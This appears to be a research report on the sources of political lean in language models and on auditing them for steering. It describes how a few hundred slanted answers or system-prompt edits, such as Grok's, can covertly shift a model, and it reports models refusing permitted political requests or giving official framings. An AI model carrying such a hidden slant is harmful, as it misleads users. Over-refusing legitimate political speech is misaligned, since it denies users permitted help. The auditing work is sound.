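On new economics questions, the gap between prompting and fine-tuning was small. Prompting moved the model 0.21 to the right, compared with 0.26 for fine-tuning, and 0.17 to the left, compared with 0.24. On the ten other subjects, left-leaning examples in the prompt produced nearly three-quarters of the fine-tuned shift, but right-leaning examples produced almost none of it (0.01, compared with 0.21). The researchers recommend few-shot prompting as a way to preview, with little compute, what a dataset will do to a model, but for the right-leaning data it would have missed nearly all of the change outside economics.

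### Ordinary tone and ordinary subjects

When the researchers rewrote the answers in the style of an ordinary chatbot but kept the content, the average shift fell from 0.20 to 0.13 on the right and from 0.19 to 0.16 on the left. Company annotators usually write in a similar style, so the lower figures are more realistic.

The answers didn't have to concern public policy either. A set of 62 slanted answers on practical business matters, such as pricing and investment portfolios, produced about three-quarters of the shift that the academic economics answers did. Another 50 answers, which gave human-resources advice that treated individual complaints as signs of systemic problems and put the affected employee's perspective first, moved the model 0.15 to the left, nearly as far as the left-leaning economics answers. The researchers built these datasets to carry a slant, but a company could write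 similar ones without thinking about politics. The resulting lean would be unintended, so it would not count as steering.

As in the experiment by Gaebler and colleagues, tests of general ability would not have revealed the change. All the copies trained on economics scored within one percentage point of the original model's 94.6% on a standard set of school mathematics problems.

The researchers asked eight open questions about ethnic groups, immigrants and similar subjects, without inviting any particular view. GPT-4.1 rated 28% of the right-trained copy's answers as extreme, including some that attributed inequality between ethnic groups to inherited traits. The figure was 1% for the left-trained copy and zero for the balanced copy and the original model. In the ordinary chatbot tone, the right-trained copy's figure dropped to 2%.

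The results were less clear-cut on prompts that pushed for extreme content. The left-trained copy became more willing to defend political violence, but the right-trained copy also scored well above the original model on the prompts designed to draw out far-left views. Even the balanced copy became more extreme on both sides. Part of this effect probably comes from a general weakening of the model's safety training, which other researchers have found after fine-tuning on many kinds of data.

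### Why "balanced" answers moved the models right

The balanced answers shifted GPT-4.1 slightly to the right on all ten subjects. Graham and colleagues repeated the experiment on Gemma-3 12B, a smaller open model from Google. Right-leaning answers moved Gemma 0.04 to the right and left-leaning ones moved it 0.09 to the left, the same directions as GPT-4.1 but by smaller amounts. The balanced answers also moved Gemma to the right, by 0.06, which was further than the right-leaning answers did.

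The starting points may explain this, since a model that starts on the left has to move right to reach the centre. Gemma's average score before training was 0.58, somewhat left of the midpoint, and the balanced answers brought it down to 0.52. On economics questions, GPT-4.1 went from 0.54 to 0.50.

Graham and colleagues explain it differently. They think balanced answers about economics still have right-wing associations compared with what the model would normally write. Gemma's forced choices fit their explanation better. Gemma picked the left-wing option only 39% of the time to begin with, and training on the balanced answers lowered that to 32%, further from an even split. Training on the right-leaning answers lowered it to 21%, so on this test they did have the larger effect.

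Under either explanation, a developer who trains a model on balanced answers could move its score to the right without wanting a right-wing model. Critics who saw only the score change could easily mistake it for steering.

### Evidence from other models

Researchers had already seen slants spread between topics in older models. Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-7B on up to about 1,000 partisan answers on a single topic and tested them on five others. GPT-3.5 trained on right-leaning answers about race became strongly right-leaning on science. For Llama-2, 100 answers about gender and sexuality were enough to shift its answers on the economy and race in either direction. On immigration, where it started roughly neutral, the 100 left-leaning answers moved it most of the way to the left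 end of the scale, but the 100 right-leaning ones hardly moved it.

Users would probably have seen smaller shifts than these, because the test prompt asked for a response reflecting "a distinct political ideology", which encouraged the models to take sides even though it listed neutrality as an option. The training answers were less blatant, because the researchers had GPT-4 write them to convey a leaning without naming it. *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025) used the same dataset and traced the spread to "general political neurons", small units inside the models that influence their stance on many topics.

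A dataset with political associations doesn't always produce the expected lean. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained two copies of Qwen2.5-32B to name favourite sports teams, using about 100 examples for each copy. One copy learned to favour teams from coastal states, and the other learned to favour teams from the American South. Terry predicted that the coastal copy would become more liberal and the southern one more conservative. Instead, both changed many of their political answers in much the same way. For example, both supported gun rights more strongly than the original model did, and both supported abortion.

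The training may only have taught the copies to express opinions, since the original model usually denied having any. It also made them less coherent, and some of the new answers may be noise. An auditor who tested only the southern copy might have mistaken its support for gun rights for a shift to the right. Training two copies on opposite slants, as both Terry and Graham et al. did, makes this mistake much easier to catch.

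Graham and colleagues did get the directions they expected from 100 answers about musical taste, which is also only indirectly linked to politics. Their answers were full sentences with opinions on country music, hip-hop and what children should listen to, so they probably give a model more to infer a political identity from than a team's name alone.

### How precisely can a developer set the lean?

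Making a model lean left or right seems easier than controlling how far it leans. In *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2025) tried to train three small open models to take each of five positions, from "progressive-left" through centre to "conservative-right". They used several thousand training examples for each position, drawn from politicians' statements, party manifestos and other political texts.

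Fine-tuning separated distant positions much better than prompting did. On the Political Compass, a questionnaire scored from −10 to 10, models prompted to be progressive-left or centrist differed by 2.4 points, and models fine-tuned for those positions differed by 7.4. Neighbouring positions were harder to separate. On economic questions, the progressive-left and left-wing models were about one point apart, and the two right-wing models were about two points apart. Neither difference was statistically significant. Telling a fine-tuned model which position to take had little further effect.

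Other methods, such as the adjustable weights that Gaebler and colleagues used, may offer finer control. A developer who relied on slanted answers might overshoot and would have to keep measuring the model to find out.

### Wikipedia, Grokipedia and receptiveness to users

Training text with no example answers can also change a model's politics. In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) collected 52,304 political articles that exist in both Wikipedia and Grokipedia, xAI's AI-written encyclopedia. They trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on the Wikipedia versions and another on the Grokipedia versions, using the same settings and about 165 million tokens, or pieces of text.

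They then measured receptiveness, or how readily a model adopts a user's argument. In each test, a simulated user defends a position on a political statement for five turns. Judge models classify the model's reply as challenging, qualifying, accepting or amplifying the user's argument, and the last two count as adopting it.

Left-wing and right-wing users defend the same positions for different reasons. Both might oppose a tax increase, one because it burdens workers and the other because it extends the power of the state. The left-right gap is how many percentage points more likely the model is to adopt the left-wing user's arguments than the right-wing user's by the end of the conversation, after adjusting for factors such as the user's apparent expertise. The gap can be positive even when both users want the model to reach the same conclusion.

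| Model | Before training | After Wikipedia | After Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +16.2 | +13.1 | −1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | +14.3 | +8.6 | +0.1 |

Neither Grokipedia figure is statistically distinguishable from zero, so the training removed the models' preference for left-wing reasoning but didn't clearly replace it with the opposite preference. Training on Wikipedia also narrowed the gap, so some of the change may come from training on encyclopedia articles of any kind. The difference between the two encyclopedias, about 14 points for the smaller model and 8.5 for the larger, is a better estimate of the effect of their content.

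The experiment by Elbouanani and colleagues shows a kind of lean that many political tests would miss. A model could write equally good essays for both sides and still give in more often to users on one side. The researchers caution that their experiment doesn't reproduce Grok, and it provides no evidence about what xAI trains Grok on.

The smaller model processed roughly 900 times as much text as each copy of GPT-4.1 trained on the academic economics answers. The two experiments measured different things, so this ratio can't be used to compare how effective the two kinds of training data are. But a developer who wanted to steer a model could produce 200 answers much more easily than an encyclopedia.

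### Would the effect survive in a full training mix?

In most of these experiments, researchers trained a finished model only on data with a single slant, whereas a company would normally mix slanted answers with many others and then continue training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) raises this objection to narrow fine-tuning in general, and reports that adding even one unrelated text for every ten training examples clearly weakened the traces such training leaves inside a model. The 200 economics answers would have been about 1.5% of the roughly 13,000 prompts that OpenAI used for example answers in 2022.

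Graham and colleagues tested part of this objection by mixing their 200 slanted answers with 200 generic ones on programming, productivity and how-to questions. The left-trained copy's average shift fell by about half, from +0.20 to +0.10, but it still leaned measurably further left than the original model on all ten subjects. The right-trained copy's average shift fell to −0.02, and only its shifts on the environment and science remained measurable. The researchers attribute the difference to GPT-4.1's existing left lean, which the right-leaning answers had to overcome. Bhatia and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained a model for and against immigration.

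Chen and colleagues had diluted their slanted data much further, mixing 1,000 partisan answers on gender and sexuality with 52,000 general-purpose examples. The slanted 2% still substantially shifted Llama-2's answers on other topics, whereas the right-leaning shift in GPT-4.1 nearly disappeared even though half the data was slanted. Differences between the experiments may explain this, since Chen and colleagues used five times as many slanted answers, an older model, and a test prompt that encouraged the model to take sides.

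Both tests diluted the slanted answers mainly with material that has little to do with politics. A company's training data would also include political answers from annotators who followed a different rule or ignored the slanted one, and those answers would counteract the slant. None of these studies mixed 200 slanted answers with several thousand balanced ones on the same subjects, which would more closely imitate a partly obeyed guideline. Until one does, it seems reasonable to expect a full training mix to shift the model less than narrow fine-tuning does, especially when the slant opposes the model's existing lean.

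The objection applies less to deliberate steering. A developer who wanted a slanted model wouldn't have to dilute the slanted answers. It could fine-tune the finished model on a few hundred of them, as the researchers did, as the last step before release.

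## How much of a model's politics comes from sources other than the guidelines?

Training on a few hundred slanted answers can shift a model's politics, but a lean can also come from pretraining text or from post-training data that no political guideline covered. A chatbot that searches the web may repeat the slant of the pages it finds, and the same model can answer differently in Chinese and in English. Developers can also edit the system prompt, as xAI has done with Grok. An auditor has to rule out all of these other sources before blaming a guideline.

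### Political text in the training data

Most companies keep their training data private, so Ceron and colleagues chose three open models whose developers publish it: OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. They took about 145,000 to 474,000 documents from each of six datasets for *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (September 2025, revised 2026). Two language models then labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, with nonpolitical documents counted as neutral.

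| Dataset | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.8 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, late pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.7 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.3 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.6 |
| Dolci SFT | OLMo 3, example answers | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.3 |
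| Dolci DPO | OLMo 3, preference data | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.5 |

The true imbalance may be larger, because in a test on news articles that people had labelled, the two models identified 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones.

Political documents are rarer in the post-training data than in the pretraining text, but they are much more one-sided. If OLMo 3 moved left during post-training, this mix could explain it without any political guideline. The imbalance might come from the people who wrote the prompts, the models that generated the answers, or the sources the developer happened to choose, but the counts don't show which. Even nonpolitical post-training data can affect a model's politics. Terry changed many of a model's political answers by training it on sports preferences.

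To find out whether models follow their data, Ceron and colleagues compared the two on eight policy issues, including migration and the welfare state. They measured the data's stance on each issue as:

stance = (supporting documents − opposing documents) / (supporting documents + opposing documents)

To measure the models' stances, the researchers used 239 statements from voting-advice websites in seven European countries. They gave each model 72 versions of every statement, 30 times per version, and recorded how consistently it agreed or disagreed. The models' stances correlated with those in the data at 0.88 on average. Pythia's correlation was only 0.66 and not statistically significant, which the researchers attributed to its many invalid answers.

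This evidence is weaker than it looks because each correlation is based on only eight issues and the pretraining datasets are very similar, with an average correlation of 0.96. Falcon's stances would therefore probably match OLMo's pretraining data about as well as they match Falcon's own. A stricter test would need a dataset with clearly different politics.

OLMo 3 already leaned in the same direction on each issue before post-training, though less strongly. Its correlation with the data rose only from 0.91 at the end of pretraining to 0.96 after training on example answers. This seems to conflict with *The political preferences of LLMs* (Rozado, 2024), which found that most of 24 chat models scored left of centre but that five base models (models with pretraining only) did not. However, Rozado called the base-model results inconclusive because base models often fail to answer test questions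 coherently. Random answers average out near the middle, so a base model can score as a centrist without having balanced views.

### State media and the language of the question

An experiment that changes the training text gives better evidence than a correlation. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, continued the pretraining of Llama-2-13b on Chinese news that the state had scripted or curated. After as few as 6,400 documents, nearly 80% of the model's answers to Chinese-language prompts were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. This added training used no annotator grades, so pretraining text alone can produce a political lean.

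Commercial models may well have learned from similar text. In CulturaX, a public training dataset, 1.64% of the Chinese documents matched state-coordinated media, rising to 24% among some documents that mention political leaders or institutions. But the experiment trained the model on this material in concentrated form after ordinary pretraining, so it probably overstates the effect the same documents would have when scattered through a full dataset.

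If commercial models learned from state media, their answers should be more favourable to the Chinese government in Chinese than in English. Nine people compared pairs of answers without knowing which language each came from, and judged the Chinese one more favourable in 75.3% of cases. In an example from the Associated Press article *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026), carried by ABC News, ChatGPT said that China is not generally considered a democracy when asked in English, but that "it depends on how you define 'democracy'" when asked in Chinese. The researchers reported no evidence that governments had set out to influence chatbots, and OpenAI need not have intended the difference either.

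Waight and colleagues studied 37 countries and found that, where media freedom is low, models were more favourable to the government in the local language than in English. Language made little difference where the press is free. The comparison between countries is only a correlation, but it gives auditors a reason to ask every question in more than one language.

### Search results

When a chatbot searches the web, it draws on the pages it retrieves, so a slant in those pages can reach the user even if training left the model balanced. *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* (2026) sorted the results of searches on US political issues into five categories, from strongly Republican to strongly Democratic, and compared each category's share with an even 20%. The moderately Democratic share was 24 percentage points above 20% in Bing's results and 14 points above it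 in ChatGPT's answers. The strongly Democratic share was about 15 points below 20% in both.

The similarity doesn't show that ChatGPT inherited its pattern from a search engine. The test used only four or five queries per chatbot, and an even split between five categories isn't an obvious standard of neutrality. But auditors can account for the influence of search fairly easily, by repeating their questions with search switched off or by saving the retrieved pages and checking whether the answer is more slanted than the pages are.

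### What post-training changes inside a model

If pretraining gives a model much of its politics, post-training could either erase that content or stop the model from expressing it. Tam (2026) argues for the second in *The Neutral Mask*, based on a comparison of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B base model with its post-trained version, Instruct.

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. Tam used 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress to find a direction in the Instruct model's numbers at layer 18 that separates Republican tweets from Democratic ones. She then gave the base and Instruct models 84 sentence openings, such as "Abortion access in America should be", and scored each one along this direction. The base model's scores ranged from −0.50 to 1.25, and the Instruct model's only from −0.01 to 0.39. The base model tended to continue in a partisan voice, while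 the Instruct model set out several perspectives.

Next, Tam broke the activity at that layer into 32,768 features, directions that may each correspond to a recognisable concept. She did this with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rebuild the activity from a few features at a time. By reading the tweets that activated the highest-ranked features most, she identified five with clear political content:

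- attacks on Joe Biden
- progressive legislative advocacy
- Republican opposition rhetoric
- crime and inflation
- social-justice advocacy on abortion and guns

All five were at zero in the Instruct model on all 84 prompts.

Tam also pushed both models along some of these directions as they generated text. When pushed towards attacks on Biden, the base model called federal diversity programmes "a joke", while the Instruct model described what the programmes are designed to do. Tam concludes that post-training left the partisan structure in place but cut its connection to the model's output.

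Tam's examples clearly show that the writing changed, but the evidence for what happened inside the model is weaker. Tam found the partisan direction in the Instruct model, and she warns in a footnote against reading the base model's scores along it as partisan. The narrower range of scores therefore doesn't show that partisanship narrowed. Showing that would require finding a partisan direction separately in the base model.

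The five features were also active only sporadically in the base model, so their inactivity is a smaller change than it sounds. The social-justice feature was active on just six of the 84 prompts, including ones about healthy breakfasts, retirement savings and buying a car. Tam also built the set of features from tweets, and the Instruct model may represent politics differently when it writes as an assistant. The absence of features that match congressional rhetoric doesn't rule out other political content.

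Tam also points out that the pushes moved both models' partisan scores by exactly the same amount, and takes this as a sign that the Instruct model's internal representation still responds. But the result follows from arithmetic. If h is the model's activity, d the direction of the push, α its strength and ω the partisan direction, then:

new score = (h + αd) · ω = h · ω + α(d · ω)

The last term doesn't depend on the model, so the shift would be identical even if post-training had removed every trace of partisanship.

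The best evidence that partisan structure survives comes from Tam's companion paper, *The Amplifying Mirror* (2026), which also suggests that this structure can still affect the model's output. Tam pushed the Instruct model along the full partisan direction and got partisan text. When completing "Raising the minimum wage to $15 would", the model cited benefits for about 41 million workers after a push to the left, and a cost of $1,200 a year for the average family after a push to the right. Some pushes failed, including a rightward one that produced an argument against repealing Obamacare. Tam also tried the full direction in *The Neutral Mask*, but her examples of the Instruct model resisting there all come from pushes along single features. She also set the strength of the push differently in the two papers. Either difference may explain why the model resisted in one and not in the other.

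Post-training thus appears to have made balanced answers this model's default while leaving partisan ones possible. This finding covers only one small model and doesn't isolate the effect of annotation guidelines. Meta's post-training combined example answers, selection among generated answers, and DPO over several rounds, any of which could have taught the model to list perspectives.

### The same recognition, different answers

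Chinese models provide a sharper contrast, because their developers work under explicit political requirements but the models don't all respond alike. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) tested nine open models on subjects that are sensitive for the Chinese Communist Party. A simple classifier could tell from a model's internal activity whether a prompt was about one of these subjects. Its perfect accuracy on the training prompts meant little, since Frank got the same result with randomly shuffled labels. For a more informative test, Frank trained the classifier on five subjects and tested it on a sixth. In the eight models tested this way, its best average accuracy was between 94% and 100%.

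The four models differed far more in their answers than in their ability to recognise the subject. Human reviewers coded the models' answers to Chinese-language prompts and could put an answer in more than one category.

| Model | Developer | Accurate | Official framing | Evasive | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Alibaba | 3% | 94% | 12% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | DeepSeek | 0% | 78% | 41% | 0% |
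| GLM-4-9B | Zhipu | 88% | 0% | 3% | 12% |
| Phi-4-mini | Microsoft | 34% | 9% | 59% | 0% |

An audit that counted only refusals would give Qwen2.5 a perfect score, and the limits of such an audit are clearer with later Qwen models. Qwen3-8B refused 25% of the Chinese prompts and the two Qwen3.5 models refused none, but a judge model gave the Qwen3.5 answers the maximum score for official framing. That score is approximate, because in a related test the same judge labelled 45% of answers as evasive, while a human reviewer labelled 16% that way.

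The language of the prompt also changed the response. GLM-Z1, another Zhipu model, gave detailed and accurate answers to all 32 English prompts but refused Chinese prompts about Tiananmen, censorship and Hong Kong. Tone can't explain the refusals, because although the Chinese prompts were all accusatory or provocative and some of the English ones were neutral, GLM-Z1 also answered the provocative English prompts.

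Frank concludes that post-training teaches a model what to do with a subject it already recognises. As evidence, he reports that removing the direction associated with political sensitivity from four models' internal activity ended their refusals. Three of them, including Microsoft's, then gave mostly accurate or partly accurate answers, but their fully accurate answers rose only from 15 to 17 out of 32. The fourth, Qwen3-8B, began to confuse historical events, putting Pearl Harbor in place of Tiananmen.

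The experiment shows that recognising a subject doesn't determine a model's response to it. It doesn't show at which stage of training the model learned that response, because Frank didn't compare the Chinese models with their base versions. A model could learn official framing from state media during pretraining, as Llama-2 did, and still recognise the subject. Responses that change with the language could come from either stage, since both pretraining text and post-training examples can differ by language.

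Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, give stronger grounds for suspecting that developers' choices affect a model's politics. They put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the questions, and the other five refused less than 3%. Switching to English reduced refusals, but by much less than the gap between Chinese and non-Chinese models. The gap also shrank on less sensitive questions, which one wouldn't expect if the Chinese models were simply less capable.

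Pan and Xu caution that their study is observational. Chinese developers may have filtered the pretraining text or blocked answers with separate software, and Chinese rules cover training data as well as annotation. Many of the refusals probably come from post-training, since models decline requests in an assistant's voice mainly because developers teach them to. It is much less certain where the official framing comes from.

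### Reluctance to criticise restrictive leaders

Models from American companies also treat some governments more gently than others. In March 2026 the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten models from six companies for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions in ten places. It published the results in July in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). Five of the places (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities, while the other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States) have no such laws or rarely enforce them.

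On average, the models refused 34% of requests about the restrictive places and 14% of those about the permissive ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 59% and 16%, respectively, and Llama 4 Maverick refused 30% and 0%. Grok 4 Fast refused none of these requests. The Board's figures for some other models are inconsistent. For example, the Board reports in its text that Gemini 3 Flash refused none of these requests, but its table on Taiwan lists a 25% refusal rate for that model.

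The Oversight Board asked everything in English, from Australia, with its own neutral system prompt and with the cloud providers' optional filters switched off. The gap therefore can't be due to the language of the question, a consumer app's hidden instructions or the user being in a restrictive country. That leaves what the models learned in training, and the Board states that it can't determine whether the cause was training data, post-training, deliberate restrictions or a combination.

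Caution about physical danger is a plausible explanation. Most models refused flyers more often than limericks, and a flyer is more likely to get somebody arrested. Models were also more likely to answer that there were no good reasons to protest when the government was restrictive. Of the explanations for those answers, 57% mentioned risk, compared with 12% for permissive governments. Llama 4 Maverick answered this way about all five restrictive places, but whenever it answered whether those governments deserved support, it said no, usually on human rights grounds. Its answers about protest therefore seem to reflect concern for the user's safety more than support for the government.

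Frank's results fit this reading. His comparison of 46 models paired questions about sensitive Chinese subjects with questions about similar Western events, such as the Kent State shootings. The Claude and Llama models showed no meaningful difference in how often they censored the two. These models may be willing to discuss Tiananmen but still hesitate to help organise a protest in Beijing.

Taiwan complicates any explanation based on local law. It strongly protects free speech, yet Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of the requests about it, compared with 7.5% for the other permissive places. The model may associate Taiwan with sensitive disputes whatever its laws allow. Deliberate restriction is more plausible for DeepSeek-V3. All 60 of its usable answers to opinion questions about China's leadership were favourable, and Chinese rules require developers to protect the national image.

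The models' own explanations don't establish where their politics come from. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote, when refusing, that it doesn't make flyers against any political leader, but it made all five that the Board requested against Donald Trump. AI companies' training records would be better evidence than anything their models write about themselves.

### Designs that could separate the causes

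The simplest way to separate the effects of pretraining from those of later training is to compare a base model with its trained version. The test has to work on both versions, for example by giving them sentences to complete or worked examples in the prompt. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) used worked examples with Llama 3.1 and OLMo models. Instruction tuning had a small or moderate effect on most questions but reversed the models' position on a few, including stay-at-home parenting for two sizes of Llama. An average over all questions could hide such reversals.

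This comparison treats the whole of post-training as one step. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) studied how much models agree with their users, using models whose developers publish a copy after each stage, including OLMo 3 and Tulu 3. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the effect of a user's stated opinion rose from 19 to 42 points during DPO. An auditor could use the same copies to find the stage at which a lean on the minimum wage appears, and to check whether it is a lean or just more agreement with whoever is asking.

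Researchers can also control the political mix at every stage. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) started from copies of Llama 3.1 8B trained on example answers that were entirely Republican, evenly mixed or entirely Democratic. On questions covered by that training, these copies scored 0.00, 0.51 and 0.98 respectively for agreement with Democrats. The researchers then applied further training in different orders and with eleven party mixes, producing 297 more copies. This design can show whether later preference training overrides earlier examples, but it varies the data, not the wording of a guideline.

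Public training data allows a more direct test. Researchers could take the OLMo 3 base model, remove the roughly 2.6% of its example answers that Ceron and colleagues' method would label as political, and repeat the post-training. A second run could keep those answers but balance left and right. If the model's lean barely changed in either run, pretraining would be the more likely source. If the lean shrank, researchers could add answers written under two versions of a guideline and measure the effect of the wording. The companies behind Claude, ChatGPT and Grok could run these tests on their own models, but outsiders can't because they lack the base models and the data.

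## Can tracking a model's answers over time reveal steering?

Outsiders who can't retrain a commercial model can still track it over time by repeatedly asking it the same questions. If a developer starts steering the model, its answers should change at some point. The tracking has to begin before the steering does. *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) points out that researchers can't find out how a chatbot would have answered a question last year if nobody asked it then.

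### A tracking protocol

The auditor writes questions whose wording will stay the same, publishes some of them, and holds back the rest. If a model becomes more even-handed on the published questions but not on the others, its developer has probably trained it for the test.

The set also needs control questions. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models* (2025), by Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, combined questions about the 2024 US election campaign with questions the campaign shouldn't affect, such as the state of the healthcare debate before 2024. It also included problems from mathematics and medical tests. If all the answers change on the same day, the developer has probably updated the whole model. If only the campaign answers change, the cause could be the news or a new political safeguard.

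Researchers need to ask the model each question many times, because a chatbot rarely gives exactly the same answer twice. Metaxa and Engler recommend 15 to 25 repeats for a reliable result. For every answer, researchers also need to record the date, the model version, the system prompt, the language, and whether the model could search the web. Even official documents often omit such details. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *The Moving Target* that developers quote test scores without saying when they measured them, and reuse the same scores for later versions.

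The judge model has to stay the same too, or a change in the judge will look like a change in the chatbot. An auditor who stores the full answers can rescore the whole series if the old judge becomes unavailable.

Next, the auditor puts the same questions to rival models on the same dates. Suppose Congress starts debating the minimum wage, and the share of a chatbot's answers that lead with job losses rises from 30% to 45%. If the share for rival chatbots rises from 30% to 40% over the same weeks, most of the change probably comes from the news. The part specific to the first chatbot is:

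relative change = (its score after − its score before) − (rivals' score after − rivals' score before)

In this case it is 15 − 10, or 5 percentage points.

Finally, the auditor tests for a break at a known date, such as the release of a new version. One method is a permutation test, which Vasilyev (2026) used in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*. The auditor calculates the gap between the average scores before and after the date, then shuffles the days thousands of times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles produce a gap at least as large, chance is an unlikely explanation.

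The date tested for a break should come from outside evidence, because an auditor who picks the point where the graph jumps will find seemingly significant breaks in almost any noisy series. A slow drift can also produce a gap between the answers before and after any date, so it helps to run the same test on a few dates when nothing is known to have happened.

### How many questions are enough?

Suppose an auditor marks each matched pair of political requests as a pass if both sides got equally good help and as a fail otherwise. The number of pairs needed for each version of the model is roughly:

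n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the pass rates of the old and new versions. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so an unchanged model triggers a false alarm one time in 20. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, meaning the test catches a real change from p₁ to p₂ four times out of five. For a fall from 95% to 90%, the formula gives about 430 pairs per version. With the 1,350 pairs in Anthropic's evaluation, the test can reliably detect a fall of about 2.6 points or more. Detecting a one-point fall would take more than 8,000 pairs.

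These figures assume that every pair is independent, but Anthropic's set has about nine pairs per topic. A model that treats one pair on abortion unfairly will probably do the same on others, so nine pairs on one topic provide less information than nine pairs on nine topics. Statisticians adjust for this by multiplying the required number of pairs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of pairs per topic and ρ is the correlation between them. With nine pairs per topic and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.8. The auditor then needs about 775 pairs to detect the five-point fall, and the smallest fall that 1,350 pairs can detect rises to about 3.6 points.

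Testing both versions on the same pairs can reduce the number of pairs needed. Some pairs are hard for any model, and those that both versions fail cancel out of the comparison, so only pairs whose result changes provide evidence of a difference. If 6% of pairs go from pass to fail and 1% go from fail to pass, the pass rate still falls by five points, but about 220 pairs are enough to detect the drop. Pairs that share a topic can still make the comparison less reliable, because a developer may change a model's answers on a few subjects at once, and the results for pairs on those subjects would then tend to change together.

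Noisier scores require larger samples. In Khetan and Khetan's role-play test, Grok's scores across the 20 scenarios had a standard deviation of 30.8 points, compared with 13.0 for Claude. If an auditor ran 20 such scenarios on each of two versions of a model and treated the scores as independent, the average would have to move about 27 points for Grok, and between 11 and 12 for Claude, for the auditor to detect the change reliably.

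### Grok's changes in 2025

Grok is the best-documented case, because its answers changed repeatedly in public and xAI made its system prompts available. In February 2025, users found an instruction in the prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". xAI's cofounder Igor Babuschkin said that an employee had added it without asking for confirmation, that Musk wasn't involved, and that xAI removed the line once users pointed it out (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*).

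In May, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about baseball or taxes. The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" made to the prompt on 14 May. The company restored the earlier version and published its prompts on GitHub.

The next changes came after Musk publicly complained in June that Grok was "parroting legacy media". Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that over the 4 July weekend xAI told Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased". xAI also told it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Users soon noticed a shift in Grok's answers. In one reply that Fortune (2025) quoted, Grok called electing more Democrats "detrimental" and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

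On 8 July Grok posted antisemitic comments and praised Hitler. Musk said it had been "too compliant to user prompts". xAI apologised and took Grok offline for a time. According to The Decoder, the company blamed an outdated instruction that had been accidentally included in the system prompt. That instruction closely resembled the line about political incorrectness that xAI had published days earlier. On 9 July, as planned, xAI replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4.

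In September 2025 the New York Times published the most systematic analysis of these changes. Its reporters put 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, to Grok through its API, using the system prompts from different dates. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* reports that Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016 when given the 16 May prompt, but named the left when given the 6 July prompt. By 11 July, when a new prompt included an instruction not to "blindly trust" mainstream media, Grok's answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy.

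The prompts didn't push every answer in the direction Musk seemed to want. The Decoder reports that Grok still leaned left on abortion and discrimination, while Heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk’s recent "corrections"* reports that its answers on social issues moved further left.

A rightward shift in more than half of the answers would be weak evidence if nearly as many had moved left, since random variation moves answers both ways. The close match between the wording of the prompts and the new answers is more convincing.

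### How much came from prompts, and how much from training?

The Times's method isolates the effect of the prompts if the reporters used the same underlying model throughout. It can't recreate exactly what users saw, because xAI also changed the model in July. The reporters tested "Unprompted Grok" too, a version for businesses that lacks the public chatbot's political instructions. It answered the same questions much more neutrally, much as ChatGPT or Gemini did. The prompts therefore probably caused most of the rightward shift that the Times measured.

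Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reaches a different conclusion. Its researchers repeated political quizzes that Rozado had given to chatbots in 2024 and found that only Grok had moved noticeably to the right. They think fine-tuning is the most likely cause. Their main example is a question about the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Grok's answer was first "misinformation and disinformation", Musk promised to fix it in the morning, and the next day the answer was low fertility. An edited prompt would explain such a fast change at least as well as new training.

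Brookings tested the public chatbot, so the shift since 2024 combines the effects of every change to the model and its instructions. The size of the shift also depended on the quiz. Grok moved clearly to the right on the Political Compass, but Pew's typology quiz classified it as an "establishment liberal".

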